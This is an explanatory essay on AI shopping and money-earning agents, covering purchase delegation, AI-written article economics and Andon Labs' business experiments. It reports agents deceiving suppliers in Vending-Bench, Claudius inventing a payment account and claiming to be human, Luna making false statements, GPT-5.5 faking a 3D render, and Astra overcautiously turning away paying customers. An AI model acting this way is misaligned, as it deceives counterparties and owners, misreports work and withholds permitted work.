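# AI agents that earn money and shop for their owners, and when the human stops deciding what to buy

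## The steps of a purchase and who performs them

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as browsing, writing, trading and paying, to reach a goal set by a person. Its owner is the person it works for and whose money it spends. Some agents can earn money as well as spend it. In principle, one agent could write articles or run a small online shop and use the income to buy food, soap or train tickets for its owner. Shopping agents are already consumer products. According to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026), Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out agents that shop on a customer's instructions in the autumn of 2026, though some retailers, including Amazon, block these agents from their sites.

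*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body in which four UK regulators work together, distinguishes agents from programs that only search the web. An agent uses what it finds to plan and then to act, for instance by paying. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from one of the four regulators, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), distinguishes agents from older automation, which follows rules that someone wrote beforehand. An agent instead works out from the circumstances when to act, when to ask, and how to balance competing aims. This second distinction is blurry, and the DRCF is willing to count some rule-based programs as agents, but it matters for shopping because simple rule-following systems have done a fair amount of household buying for years.

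People who delegate a task face what economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent may know more than the principal (here, the owner) or have different goals, and the principal often can't tell which. A house seller whose broker urges a quick sale doesn't know whether the broker has read the market well or just wants the commission this month. With people, the usual remedy is a contract that pays the broker more when the seller does better. Software doesn't benefit from a commission, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on the economics of AI agents. But owners can't state all their preferences, agents misread some of what owners do state, and the company that supplies the agent has its own commercial interests. The chapter compares an agent that a shopping platform lends its customers to bowling-alley shoes, which are easy to put on but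 useless anywhere else. Such an agent may also steer customers toward whatever suits the platform. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, includes sponsored products (listings that sellers have paid for) among its recommendations, as Techlicious reported. The chapter says owners want "capable, knowledgeable, and faithful agents". An agent that lacks any of these qualities can make a bad purchase, and the owner can rarely tell from the purchase alone which one was missing.

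### The purchase loop

A purchase has about seven steps, and clicking "buy" is one of the later ones. Suppose the filter in a household's water pitcher will soon need replacing.

1. Wanting. The owner notices that the water tastes of chlorine again and decides to replace the filter.
2. Setting criteria. The new one has to fit the pitcher, cost less than, say, $12, and arrive by the weekend. Owners rarely spell all of this out, even to themselves.
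3. Searching. The owner finds out what is on sale: the maker's own cartridge, a pack of three, several cheaper copies from unfamiliar brands.
4. Choosing. The owner settles on one of them.
5. Approving. The owner confirms this particular purchase, at this price and from this seller, before the money moves.
6. Paying. The money moves.
7. Checking what arrived. The owner opens the parcel and tries the cartridge. If it leaks, it goes back.

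In the last step, the result of one purchase informs the next. The pitcher needs another filter in a couple of months, and the memory of the leaky one should change the criteria for choosing it.

A person who shops alone chooses, approves and pays in a single tap, and today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. When an agent sends the payment instead, the payment no longer shows whether the owner authorized the purchase or whether the order matches what the owner wanted. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by agents, starts from this problem.

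### Who performs each step

Owners can delegate different combinations of the steps in a purchase to software. They do so because, as with any go-between, its time is less valuable than theirs or it does the job better. The table compares four arrangements. In the last one, the owner gives a standing instruction, which is advance permission to buy within stated limits without approval of each purchase.

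| Step | Owner shops alone | Assistant only recommends | Agent buys after approval | Agent buys under a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner, in advance |
| Setting criteria | Owner | Owner, perhaps with prompting | Owner; agent fills the gaps | Owner sets limits; agent fills the gaps |
| Searching | Owner | Assistant | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing | Owner | Owner, from a short list | Agent proposes; owner can refuse | Agent, within the limits |
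| Approving | Owner | Owner | Owner | Nobody |
| Paying | Owner | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| Checking what arrived | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner, if anyone |

Most real products roughly match one of the columns. Alexa for Shopping's Scheduled Actions can put items in a cart or bring up recommendations, which the customer then reviews before checkout, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). This makes it an assistant that can start some steps itself. Google's agentic checkout belongs one column further along, because the agent tries to make the purchase once the customer confirms. The approval covers only that item at roughly the confirmed price. If the product has sold out or its price has changed significantly, the purchase fails and Google notifies the customer.

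AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* writes the line between the last two columns into software as two modes. In "Human Present" mode, the owner sees the finished order and explicitly approves both the order and the payment. In "Human Not Present" mode, the owner approves a set of constraints. The agent later puts together an order and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant checks the order against each constraint before completing the sale. Every type of constraint must come with a procedure that a computer can run to evaluate it. That works for a price ceiling but not for "a decent filter", so the agent has to judge what the owner meant by decent. Google added the second mode in April 2026 and has since donated AP2 to an industry body called the FIDO Alliance. The Next Web's *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart* gives the example of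 an agent that buys limited-release tickets the moment they go on sale, which an owner who had to approve each order might well miss.

A household can choose different columns for different purchases. The CMA sketches a personal finance agent that looks for better deals on broadband and insurance and takes the actions its owner has approved, but alerts the owner before any decision with a large or irreversible effect. An owner might let the agent reorder filters without asking but insist on seeing every insurance policy first.

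### What it means for the human to leave the loop

The phrase "the human has left the loop" can mean that the owner no longer approves payments, no longer chooses the product, or no longer decides what is wanted. Someone who could see the household's orders and messages could test for each.

An observer can tell whether the owner approves purchases by checking what happens when the owner does nothing. If the owner spends a month in hospital without a phone, and during that month a filter arrives and is charged to the owner's card, the owner was not approving purchases. Where a shop uses AP2, the observer can instead check whether the owner or the agent signed the final order.

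Machines with no AI in them passed this test ten years ago. In February 2016 Amazon (2016) and the filter company Brita announced a $44.99 pitcher with a Wi-Fi connection and a counter that tracks how much water has run through the filter. The pitcher orders a replacement when the total nears the filter's capacity of roughly 40 gallons, which Time (2016) put at about two months of use. The owner registers the pitcher, connects it to the home network and signs up for the ordering service once. After that, filters keep arriving even if the owner is in the hospital.

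Subscriptions do the same by calendar instead of by counter, and on a much larger scale. Amazon says its Subscribe & Save programme, which sends customers the same goods at an interval they pick, from weekly to every six months, has tens of millions of subscribers and hundreds of millions of subscriptions. Before each delivery, the company emails a reminder with the products and prices, and the customer can skip the delivery or cancel. The purchase goes ahead if the customer does nothing, whereas approval would require them to say yes. The price can also rise between deliveries. Amazon's *Subscribe & Save* help page guarantees only that it won't exceed the price in the reminder email, which a busy customer may never open. The same page includes a case where the customer's approval is required. Americans who receive food aid on an Electronic Benefits Transfer card can't use it for these subscriptions,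 because they must enter a PIN before each purchase.

This history doesn't quite match how economists expect delegation to unfold. In a 2025 draft of their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues foresaw a first stage in which agents help with separate tasks while "decision rights remain unchanged". That may hold for hiring or house-hunting, but buyers of household supplies had already given up one decision right, the approval of each payment, to systems that reordered according to a counter or a calendar.

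Choosing needs a different test, which is to count how many products on sale that day fit what the owner had said before the search began. The owner chose the product if it was the only one that fit, but the agent chose it if, say, forty fit and the owner never compared any of them. By this test the Brita customer still chooses, because picking the pitcher also settled which kind of filter will keep arriving.

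Choosing a product and approving its purchase are separate steps, and an owner can do one without the other. Amazon's assistant has an Auto Buy function, which Modern Retail's *Amazon's shopping bot Rufus can now automatically buy products for you* tested when the assistant was still called Rufus. The customer opens a product's page, types something like "Buy these headphones for me when they're 30% off", and ticks a box to confirm. When the price drops, the assistant buys the product, and the customer has 24 hours to cancel. The owner has fully chosen the product, but whether the tick counts as approval is arguable, since it settles the item and the price condition but leaves the date open. It doesn't count under the hospital test, which makes some sense because the money may move weeks later, after the owner has bought other headphones elsewhere. If an agent instead looks through forty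 cartridges and presents one, and the owner taps "yes", the owner approves every payment but has no part in the choice except the power to refuse.

To test who decides what is wanted, the observer could go through a year of deliveries and note each new kind of good. If the owner is deciding, each one will follow an earlier request, made in words or through an act such as buying a pitcher that takes filters. If new kinds of goods keep arriving without one, the agent is deciding what the household wants. The pitcher and the subscription control only when the next filter arrives, so they could never order a kettle the owner hadn't asked for. The CMA thinks personal agents might follow today's chatbots, and these "systems that anticipate needs and execute transactions on the user's behalf" could order one.

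This test is the weakest of the three because it misses persuasion. If an agent remarks on Monday that the kettle looks scaled up and the owner asks for descaler on Tuesday, the records show that the request came from the owner. Shahidi and colleagues describe a benign version, in which an agent notices that a home buyer keeps favouring houses with large windows near parks and says so, which helps the buyer see what they care about. An agent trying to sell houses near parks could leave much the same records.

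### An invented household

In an invented example, an owner gives an agent $200 and a single instruction: earn money by writing articles, and use the proceeds to keep the house stocked with supplies. The $200 is only for the costs of writing and publishing. The household uses coffee, dish soap and toilet paper, and its water pitcher needs a new filter every two months.

Read literally, this is a standing instruction to buy without approval, limited only by the balance. The agent chooses the products, because the instruction names none and a great many coffees and soaps would satisfy it. The owner still determines most of what kinds of things to buy. A stranger who read the instruction and looked round the kitchen could write nearly the whole shopping list, though people would disagree about borderline items. Supplies probably include a new dish brush but probably not a new kettle.

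Small additions to the instructions can return some of these decisions to the owner. If the owner adds "ask me before each order", the owner approves each purchase, but the agent still picks the soap. Adding "always the same filter as last time" lets the owner choose the filter, while the agent keeps making payments without anyone's approval. Neither addition affects how the agent earns the money, and the owner may never read the articles that fund the orders.

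## Earning money by writing articles and doing online jobs

The agent in the invented household has $200 for expenses and an instruction to earn money by writing. It first has to pick a subject and an outlet, and the outlet determines who pays. A magazine or a company blog pays a fee for the article and handles finding readers. If the agent runs its own website, the money comes from advertisers, from shops that pay a commission when a visitor follows a link and buys something, or from subscribers. The agent could also do freelance jobs instead, such as drawing a floor plan or cleaning up a recording.

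| Source of income | Who pays | When the money comes | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per piece | A publisher or company | When it accepts the article | A buyer |
| Display advertising | An advertising network | When visitors see or click the adverts | Many visitors |
| Commissions on linked products | A shop | When a visitor follows the link and buys | Visitors who are about to buy something |
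| Subscriptions | Readers | Every month | Readers who come back |
| Freelance jobs | A client | When the client accepts the work | A client |

Fees look like the safest of these because a buyer pays even if nobody reads the article. But a company that is content with AI text has little reason to pay the household's agent $20, since it can produce the text itself for about a dollar, as the calculation below shows. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by the marketing agency Graphite, puts the cost of human writing at hundreds of dollars, which companies hope to save by using AI. The remaining fees probably go to writers who have interviewed someone, tested the product or become well known.

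Owners of existing AI-written websites mostly earn their money from passing visitors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a tool that scores fifteen pages of a website to decide whether AI wrote most of its text, and examines how about 10,000 AI-written sites make money. AdSense, Google's entry-level advertising network, appeared on 16.9% of these sites and 12.1% of other sites. Networks that accept only high-quality sites, or that auction each advert to get a better price, appeared on 3.7% of the AI-written sites and 6.3% of the others. The gap was wider for subscription and donation links, which appeared on 3.1% of the AI-written sites and 8.6% of the others. So the household's agent would most likely earn money from advertising and commissions too.

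### What forty articles cost and earn

Suppose the agent runs a site about kitchen equipment and publishes forty articles a month. For each article, it reads 50,000 tokens of source material and writes 10,000 tokens of notes and drafts. (Tokens are the word fragments that AI companies charge for.) Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so each article costs 40 cents for reading and 40 cents for writing. Forty articles cost $32, and hosting and a web address add $7, bringing the total to $39 a month. All the inputs except the token prices are invented.

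The income rates are invented as well. Each visit brings 0.8 cents from advertising. One visitor in a hundred buys something that pays a $2 commission, which adds 2 cents per visit on average. The month's profit is then

profit = $0.028 × visits − $39

With 12,000 visits, the site takes in $336 and makes a $297 profit. With 1,200 visits, it takes in $33.60 and loses about $5. It breaks even at just under 1,400 visits. If the household's supplies cost $60 a month, the site needs about 3,500 visits to pay for them. If nobody visits, the $200 lasts five months.

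Making the writing cheaper hardly changes this, because in this example the text is already nearly free and readers are scarce. If the text cost nothing, the owner would gain $32 a month, as much as about 1,140 extra visits would bring. A tenfold change in the number of visitors is worth about $300.

### How many people read AI-written articles

The agent has a lot of competition. Graphite ran three AI detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and classed 49.9% of those published in the first quarter of 2026 as mainly AI-written. The share had stayed near half since early 2025. Graphite guesses that publishers noticed such articles do badly in search and stopped increasing production. AI-written articles are hard to count because many articles now mix human and AI work, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out.

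AI text makes up a smaller share of the whole web than of new pages, because most pages are old, but that share is growing faster than before. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of crawlable pages in all languages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives a much lower figure of 10% for English pages in July 2026, but over a third for those published since ChatGPT's release. Pew counts the pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues correct for both false positives and missed AI text, which may explain part of the gap.

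AI text is more common on sites that few people are likely to find. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, which includes personal sites and small businesses, and on 11.6% in the most-linked group. A new site about kitchen equipment starts in the least-linked group. However, none of these studies measured how many people read the pages.

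In November 2024, SE Ranking, a company that sells software for improving a site's position in search results, bought 20 new web addresses and published 100 AI-written how-to articles on each, with no human editing, images or links between pages. It chose questions that few other sites were competing to answer. According to Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, written by the company's marketing chief, Google listed 71% of the pages within 36 days, and the sites drew 782 clicks in the first two and a half months. After about three months, the share of pages ranking in the top 100 results for at least one search fell from 28% to 3%. After sixteen months, the 2,000 articles had received 1,381 clicks from Google.

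At the invented 2.8 cents a visit, that traffic would earn about $39 in sixteen months, which is what the household's site spends in one month. An article that costs 80 cents to write pays for itself after 29 visits, and the articles in the test averaged 0.7. The test is harsh in some ways, because it counts only visitors from Google, the company used a one-click writing tool from 2024, and nobody changed the sites after publishing. An agent in December 2026 could write better articles, add pictures and revise whatever does badly. It still couldn't give a new site a reputation, and the company blames the collapse partly on the lack of links from other sites.

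Khromova (2026), in *How AI-generated content performs in search*, reports that SE Ranking also published six AI drafts on its own well-known blog after its staff revised them. These drew 2,377 clicks in about a year, more than the 2,000 unedited articles drew in sixteen months, though one of the six accounted for 1,661. The six differed from the 2,000 in both editing and website, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. At the example's rates, their clicks would be worth only $67, which would pay for little editing time.

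Human-written articles also tend to rank higher in Google's results as a whole. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and classed 14% of the articles there as AI-generated. Search results include many articles from before ChatGPT existed, so that 14% can't fairly be compared with the half of new articles that AI writes. The order of the results is better evidence. Only 7% of the articles in first place were AI-generated, and when Graphite compared an AI-written and a human-written page for the same search term, the human-written one tended to rank higher. Older and better-known sites may use less AI, so the text itself may not be the cause.

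In 2025, He and Govindan sent Bing 10,000 how-to queries and found that AI-written sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for other sites. For 44% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results led to an AI-written site. But two thirds of those sites used web addresses that were already in the Internet Archive before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, once belonged to a nonprofit called the Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. The figures also exclude sites that never reached Bing's top 20. Together with SE Ranking's results, these findings suggest that a site's history matters more than whether a person wrote the text, which would still put an agent starting a new site at a disadvantage.

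Some owners respond by publishing a very large number of articles. He and Govindan found 18 sites, with over 290,000 posts in total, whose advertising income went to a single AdSense account. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. With that many posts, an owner can accept very few readers for each. Outsiders don't know whether this owner makes a profit, and the existence of the sites doesn't prove it.

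### What search engines and publishers allow

Google does not ban AI text. According to Khromova's summary, Google wants content to be good and useful to people however it is made, but using AI to manipulate search rankings breaks its spam policies. A Google spokesperson told Axios, for *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that not everything made with AI is spam. If the household's forty articles compare real product specifications and answer a question that other pages answer badly, the site is probably fine. If the agent just rewords the top ten results forty times, Google has grounds to demote the site. Google has also changed its ranking systems in recent years to demote pages written mainly for search engines, according to *It Works Until It Doesn't*, a newsletter article by the search specialist lilyraynyc.

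Google's enforcement against spam is hard to predict. Lakhani, writing for the affiliate-marketing site Affiverse, describes a man who published thousands of template-based product pages on three sites within hours. Each site got around 200 clicks in its first couple of months, then none after a Google spam update that December. This is a single anecdote from the trade, and SE Ranking saw roughly the opposite with its own pages. The share of them in the top 100 search results rose from 3% to 20% after Google's August 2025 spam update, though most of the sites that gained visitors soon lost them again.

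Other outlets can be stricter because they decide whom to pay. Medium, a publishing platform that pays writers from reader subscriptions, made AI-generated stories ineligible for these payments in May 2024. The more selective advertising networks can also reject a site.

A few sites earn money without readers. He and Govindan describe 32 look-alike sites that carry no adverts or commission links. Their articles link to other websites, whose owners pay a Russian network called SAPE for the links, hoping to rise in search results. An agent told only to "earn money by writing articles" might well discover this business, and the agent's owner might not notice, since the site would look like any other blog. The business depends on manipulating search rankings, so a search engine that detects the scheme can suddenly end it.

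### Collecting the money

Even if an agent attracts readers, it usually needs a person to receive the money. *I Tried to Make Money as an AI Agent*, by Heax AI Agent, is an agent's own account of trying to sell a digital product on Gumroad, an online marketplace. The registration page had a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The shop also needed an account with Stripe or PayPal, which must verify their customers' identities, and the agent couldn't pass that check without a passport. The post lists tax compliance as another task an agent can't do alone. The product stayed an unpublished draft and earned nothing. The agent then moved to a publishing platform that requires only an email address and pays in cryptocurrency, but the post reports no income from there either.

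This is a single anecdote, and part of it is going out of date. The agent attributed its trouble with the CAPTCHA to its poor grasp of images. Anthropic now reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completes 89.3% of the tasks in part of OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. A site may still forbid automated registration. The identity and tax checks will remain however much the models improve, because they exist to find a person or company answerable for the account. In practice, the owner opens the accounts and gives the tax details once, and the agent works under the owner's name. The law determines whose income the earnings are.

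In operators' success stories, a person has usually done this kind of work and more. *I gave my AI agent $50* (itsMeBennyB, 2026) describes an agent that earned $880 in a week from 26 sales of AI prompt collections on Gumroad. The agent wrote and designed the products and built the website. Its owner solved the CAPTCHAs, approved the agent's posts on X, and wrote the Reddit post that over 200,000 people saw. Buyers paid about $34 on average for products that were free or priced at $12, and the owner thinks they were partly backing the experiment. That would be hard for a second agent to repeat, and harder still if many tried. The account is also an anecdote, and people whose agents spent $50 and earned nothing have less reason to post about it.

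### Freelance jobs and the Remote Labor Index

Freelance work doesn't depend on an audience. One client with a $200 job earns the household as much as 7,000 visits to its website. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work agents can do, using 240 projects that professionals had completed, most of them freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects include 3D models, animated adverts, floor plans and data analysis. The median project had cost $200 and taken the professional 11.5 hours.

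Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three people compare the two versions and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as the commissioned work. The index is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

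In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of the eight minutes required. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better test conditions also explain part of the rise. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, whereas in the mid-2026 tests each agent had professional software, up to 24 hours, a second agent to criticize its drafts, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5.

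Those budgets matter to an owner who wants a profit. Suppose the agent takes $200 jobs at random, clients pay only for work as good as a professional's, and it succeeds 41.3% of the time. It then earns about $83 per job attempted, less than the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed to spend. Few owners would let an agent take jobs at random, and most attempts should cost less than the cap. But the owner has to know which jobs the agent is good at, and the agent is a poor judge of that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human ones, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, which a client would have discovered on opening the model.

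The index also omits the hardest part of freelancing, because each project begins after the client has chosen a freelancer, agreed on a price and written a complete brief. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to clients and told the agents not to ask questions. They also excluded search optimization, because its results take time to judge, and content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. The 41.3% therefore doesn't cover articles, where competition from other people's agents is likely to be worst.

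A freelancer has to win the job, and clients choose freelancers by their past work. The professionals recruited for the index had verified Upwork accounts and averaged 89 earlier jobs and $23,364 in earnings there. The household's agent could match their work on some projects and still lose every bid, because its account would be new and have no past jobs.

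## Running a business with real money

An agent that runs its own shop can earn money without first winning a client, by buying or making things and selling them for more than they cost. Since early 2025 Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of office vending machines, a shop, a café and fifteen online businesses. The owner in the invented household could try something similar with the $200, though most of these businesses lost money.

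### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The experiments began in Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop for about a month in early 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. When the shelves needed restocking, it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff did the physical work for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

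Claudius found suppliers easily but was bad at pricing. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. Employees started ordering tungsten cubes as a joke, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. One night it began claiming to be human, and the next morning it promised to put on a blue blazer and deliver orders in person.

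The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes, and that better tools would fix many of the other errors.

For the next phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), lists the new tools, including a customer database, a web browser and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius still had no way to pay for anything, so a human checked every purchase. The business spread to New York and London, and by December 2025 weeks with a negative profit margin had mostly disappeared.

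Several things changed at once, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic attributes much of it to a procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became realistic. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight lenient requests for each one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

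Customers could still trick the agents. An engineer proposed locking in a price for January's onions, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. Anthropic also lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

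Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that after a year he doubted humans could do much better at the job. His company sells this kind of test and now offers a platform for running businesses with agents, so he has reasons to be enthusiastic. An office machine is also a sheltered business, because its customers walk past several times a day and many of them work on AI and enjoy buying from an AI.

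### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs the vending business as a simulation, which lets it compare many models under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and a machine on a San Francisco street, and tries to finish one simulated year with as much money as possible. It pays $2 a day for the spot. It finds suppliers on the web, haggles with them by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. If the agent can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early.

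The table shows the highest average balances as of late September 2026. It combines the leaderboard with results in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
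| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The averages come from five or six runs per model and have margins of error of $1,000 to $2,000, so the order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The best models kept working at the same rate all year and bought at good prices. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulation, about four times GPT-6 Astra's result, though no person has necessarily earned that much.

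The balances do not include the cost of running the model. An agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a simulated year. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens written by Claude Fable 5.2, so at that price the agent's output would cost $2,400 to $4,000, not counting the tokens it reads. The better models would still make a profit.

Some of the models were dishonest with suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A real supplier would eventually stop delivering to such an agent or sue its owner.

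### A shop in San Francisco

By the spring of 2026, Andon Labs considered vending machines "too easy" for the best models, according to its announcement, quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in the Cow Hollow district and handed the business to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna got $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to open a store and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

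Andon Market opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought that unlikely, and they were right. When a reporter from SFGATE visited in September, screens in the shop showed that the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. It was a sunny weekday afternoon, and the reporter found no other customers and little worth buying. The reporter had to ask Luna by telephone for a can of Olipop soda, and Luna answered that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the SFGATE article at length.

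Much of the difficulty comes from the rent, which Accounting Today reports as $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day. If half the price of a $25 candle were profit, to take a hypothetical margin, the shop would have to sell twenty candles a day to cover the rent, before paying its staff. Accounting Today describes the lease as Andon Labs' own commitment, separate from Luna's budget. If so, the shop's true loss is well above $40,000, although some of the money Luna spent went on stock that hasn't sold yet.

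Luna also makes mistakes that a human manager probably wouldn't. It placed large unnecessary orders and got the staff schedule wrong. According to *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, Luna also made false statements about the store and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

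The SFGATE reporter objected that an experiment can't give proper results if people approve the agent's decisions. That is a fair objection to the claim that Luna runs the shop. A clerk similarly told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. But human approval of a dismissal doesn't explain why the shop was empty. The lack of pressure to sell may be part of the reason. In April, the store lead told an Axios reporter, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Some customers that day had come because they had heard about the experiment, and an ordinary gift shop run by an agent couldn't count on such customers.

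### A café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent that used Google's Gemini. Mona had about $21,000, and human baristas took its instructions over Slack. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000, according to Associated Press figures cited in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Some of the spending went on setup, so a single month's figures make the business look worse than it was.

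Mona handled the paperwork well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with bakeries. It was much worse at daily ordering. Some days it bought too much bread, and other days it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, and when the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this from Andon Labs' own account, along with an order for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes to replace the fresh ones in sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

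Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When an old order drops out of the window, the agent can't take it into account when placing new ones. That can't explain the egg order, though, since Mona could have asked about the kitchen before placing it.

Both the shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs post, gives high rent and human staff wages as reasons. Andon Labs says both businesses have improved with each better model and expects them to become profitable.

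### Make Me a Million-Bench

An online business can avoid rent and wages. In December 2026 Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which agents had to think of an online business and make as much profit as they could. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The businesses opened on November 30 and ran for 77 hours.

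In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited messages to potential customers. Businesses had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot. Humans were not supposed to help, although the agents could apparently pass some tasks to a person.

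All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total. The sales and losses below come from Andon Labs' page and the revenue from Faisal.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first by hardly trading. It spent an average of $65 per business on adverts. It would not agree to a website's terms of service for any of its businesses, and it asked for human help 21 times. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away people who were ready to pay. Andon Labs said Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), the company added that this conclusion came more from pessimism than from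 data.

Fable was the only model that sold anything regularly. Builders paid $316 for four reports showing that a building meets the energy code, which they need for permits. Two customers paid a total of $338 for funeral programmes printed or designed the same day. The other five sales, from a Santa-themed site and a translation service, brought in about $44. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen and also the largest loss, because it spent about $841.

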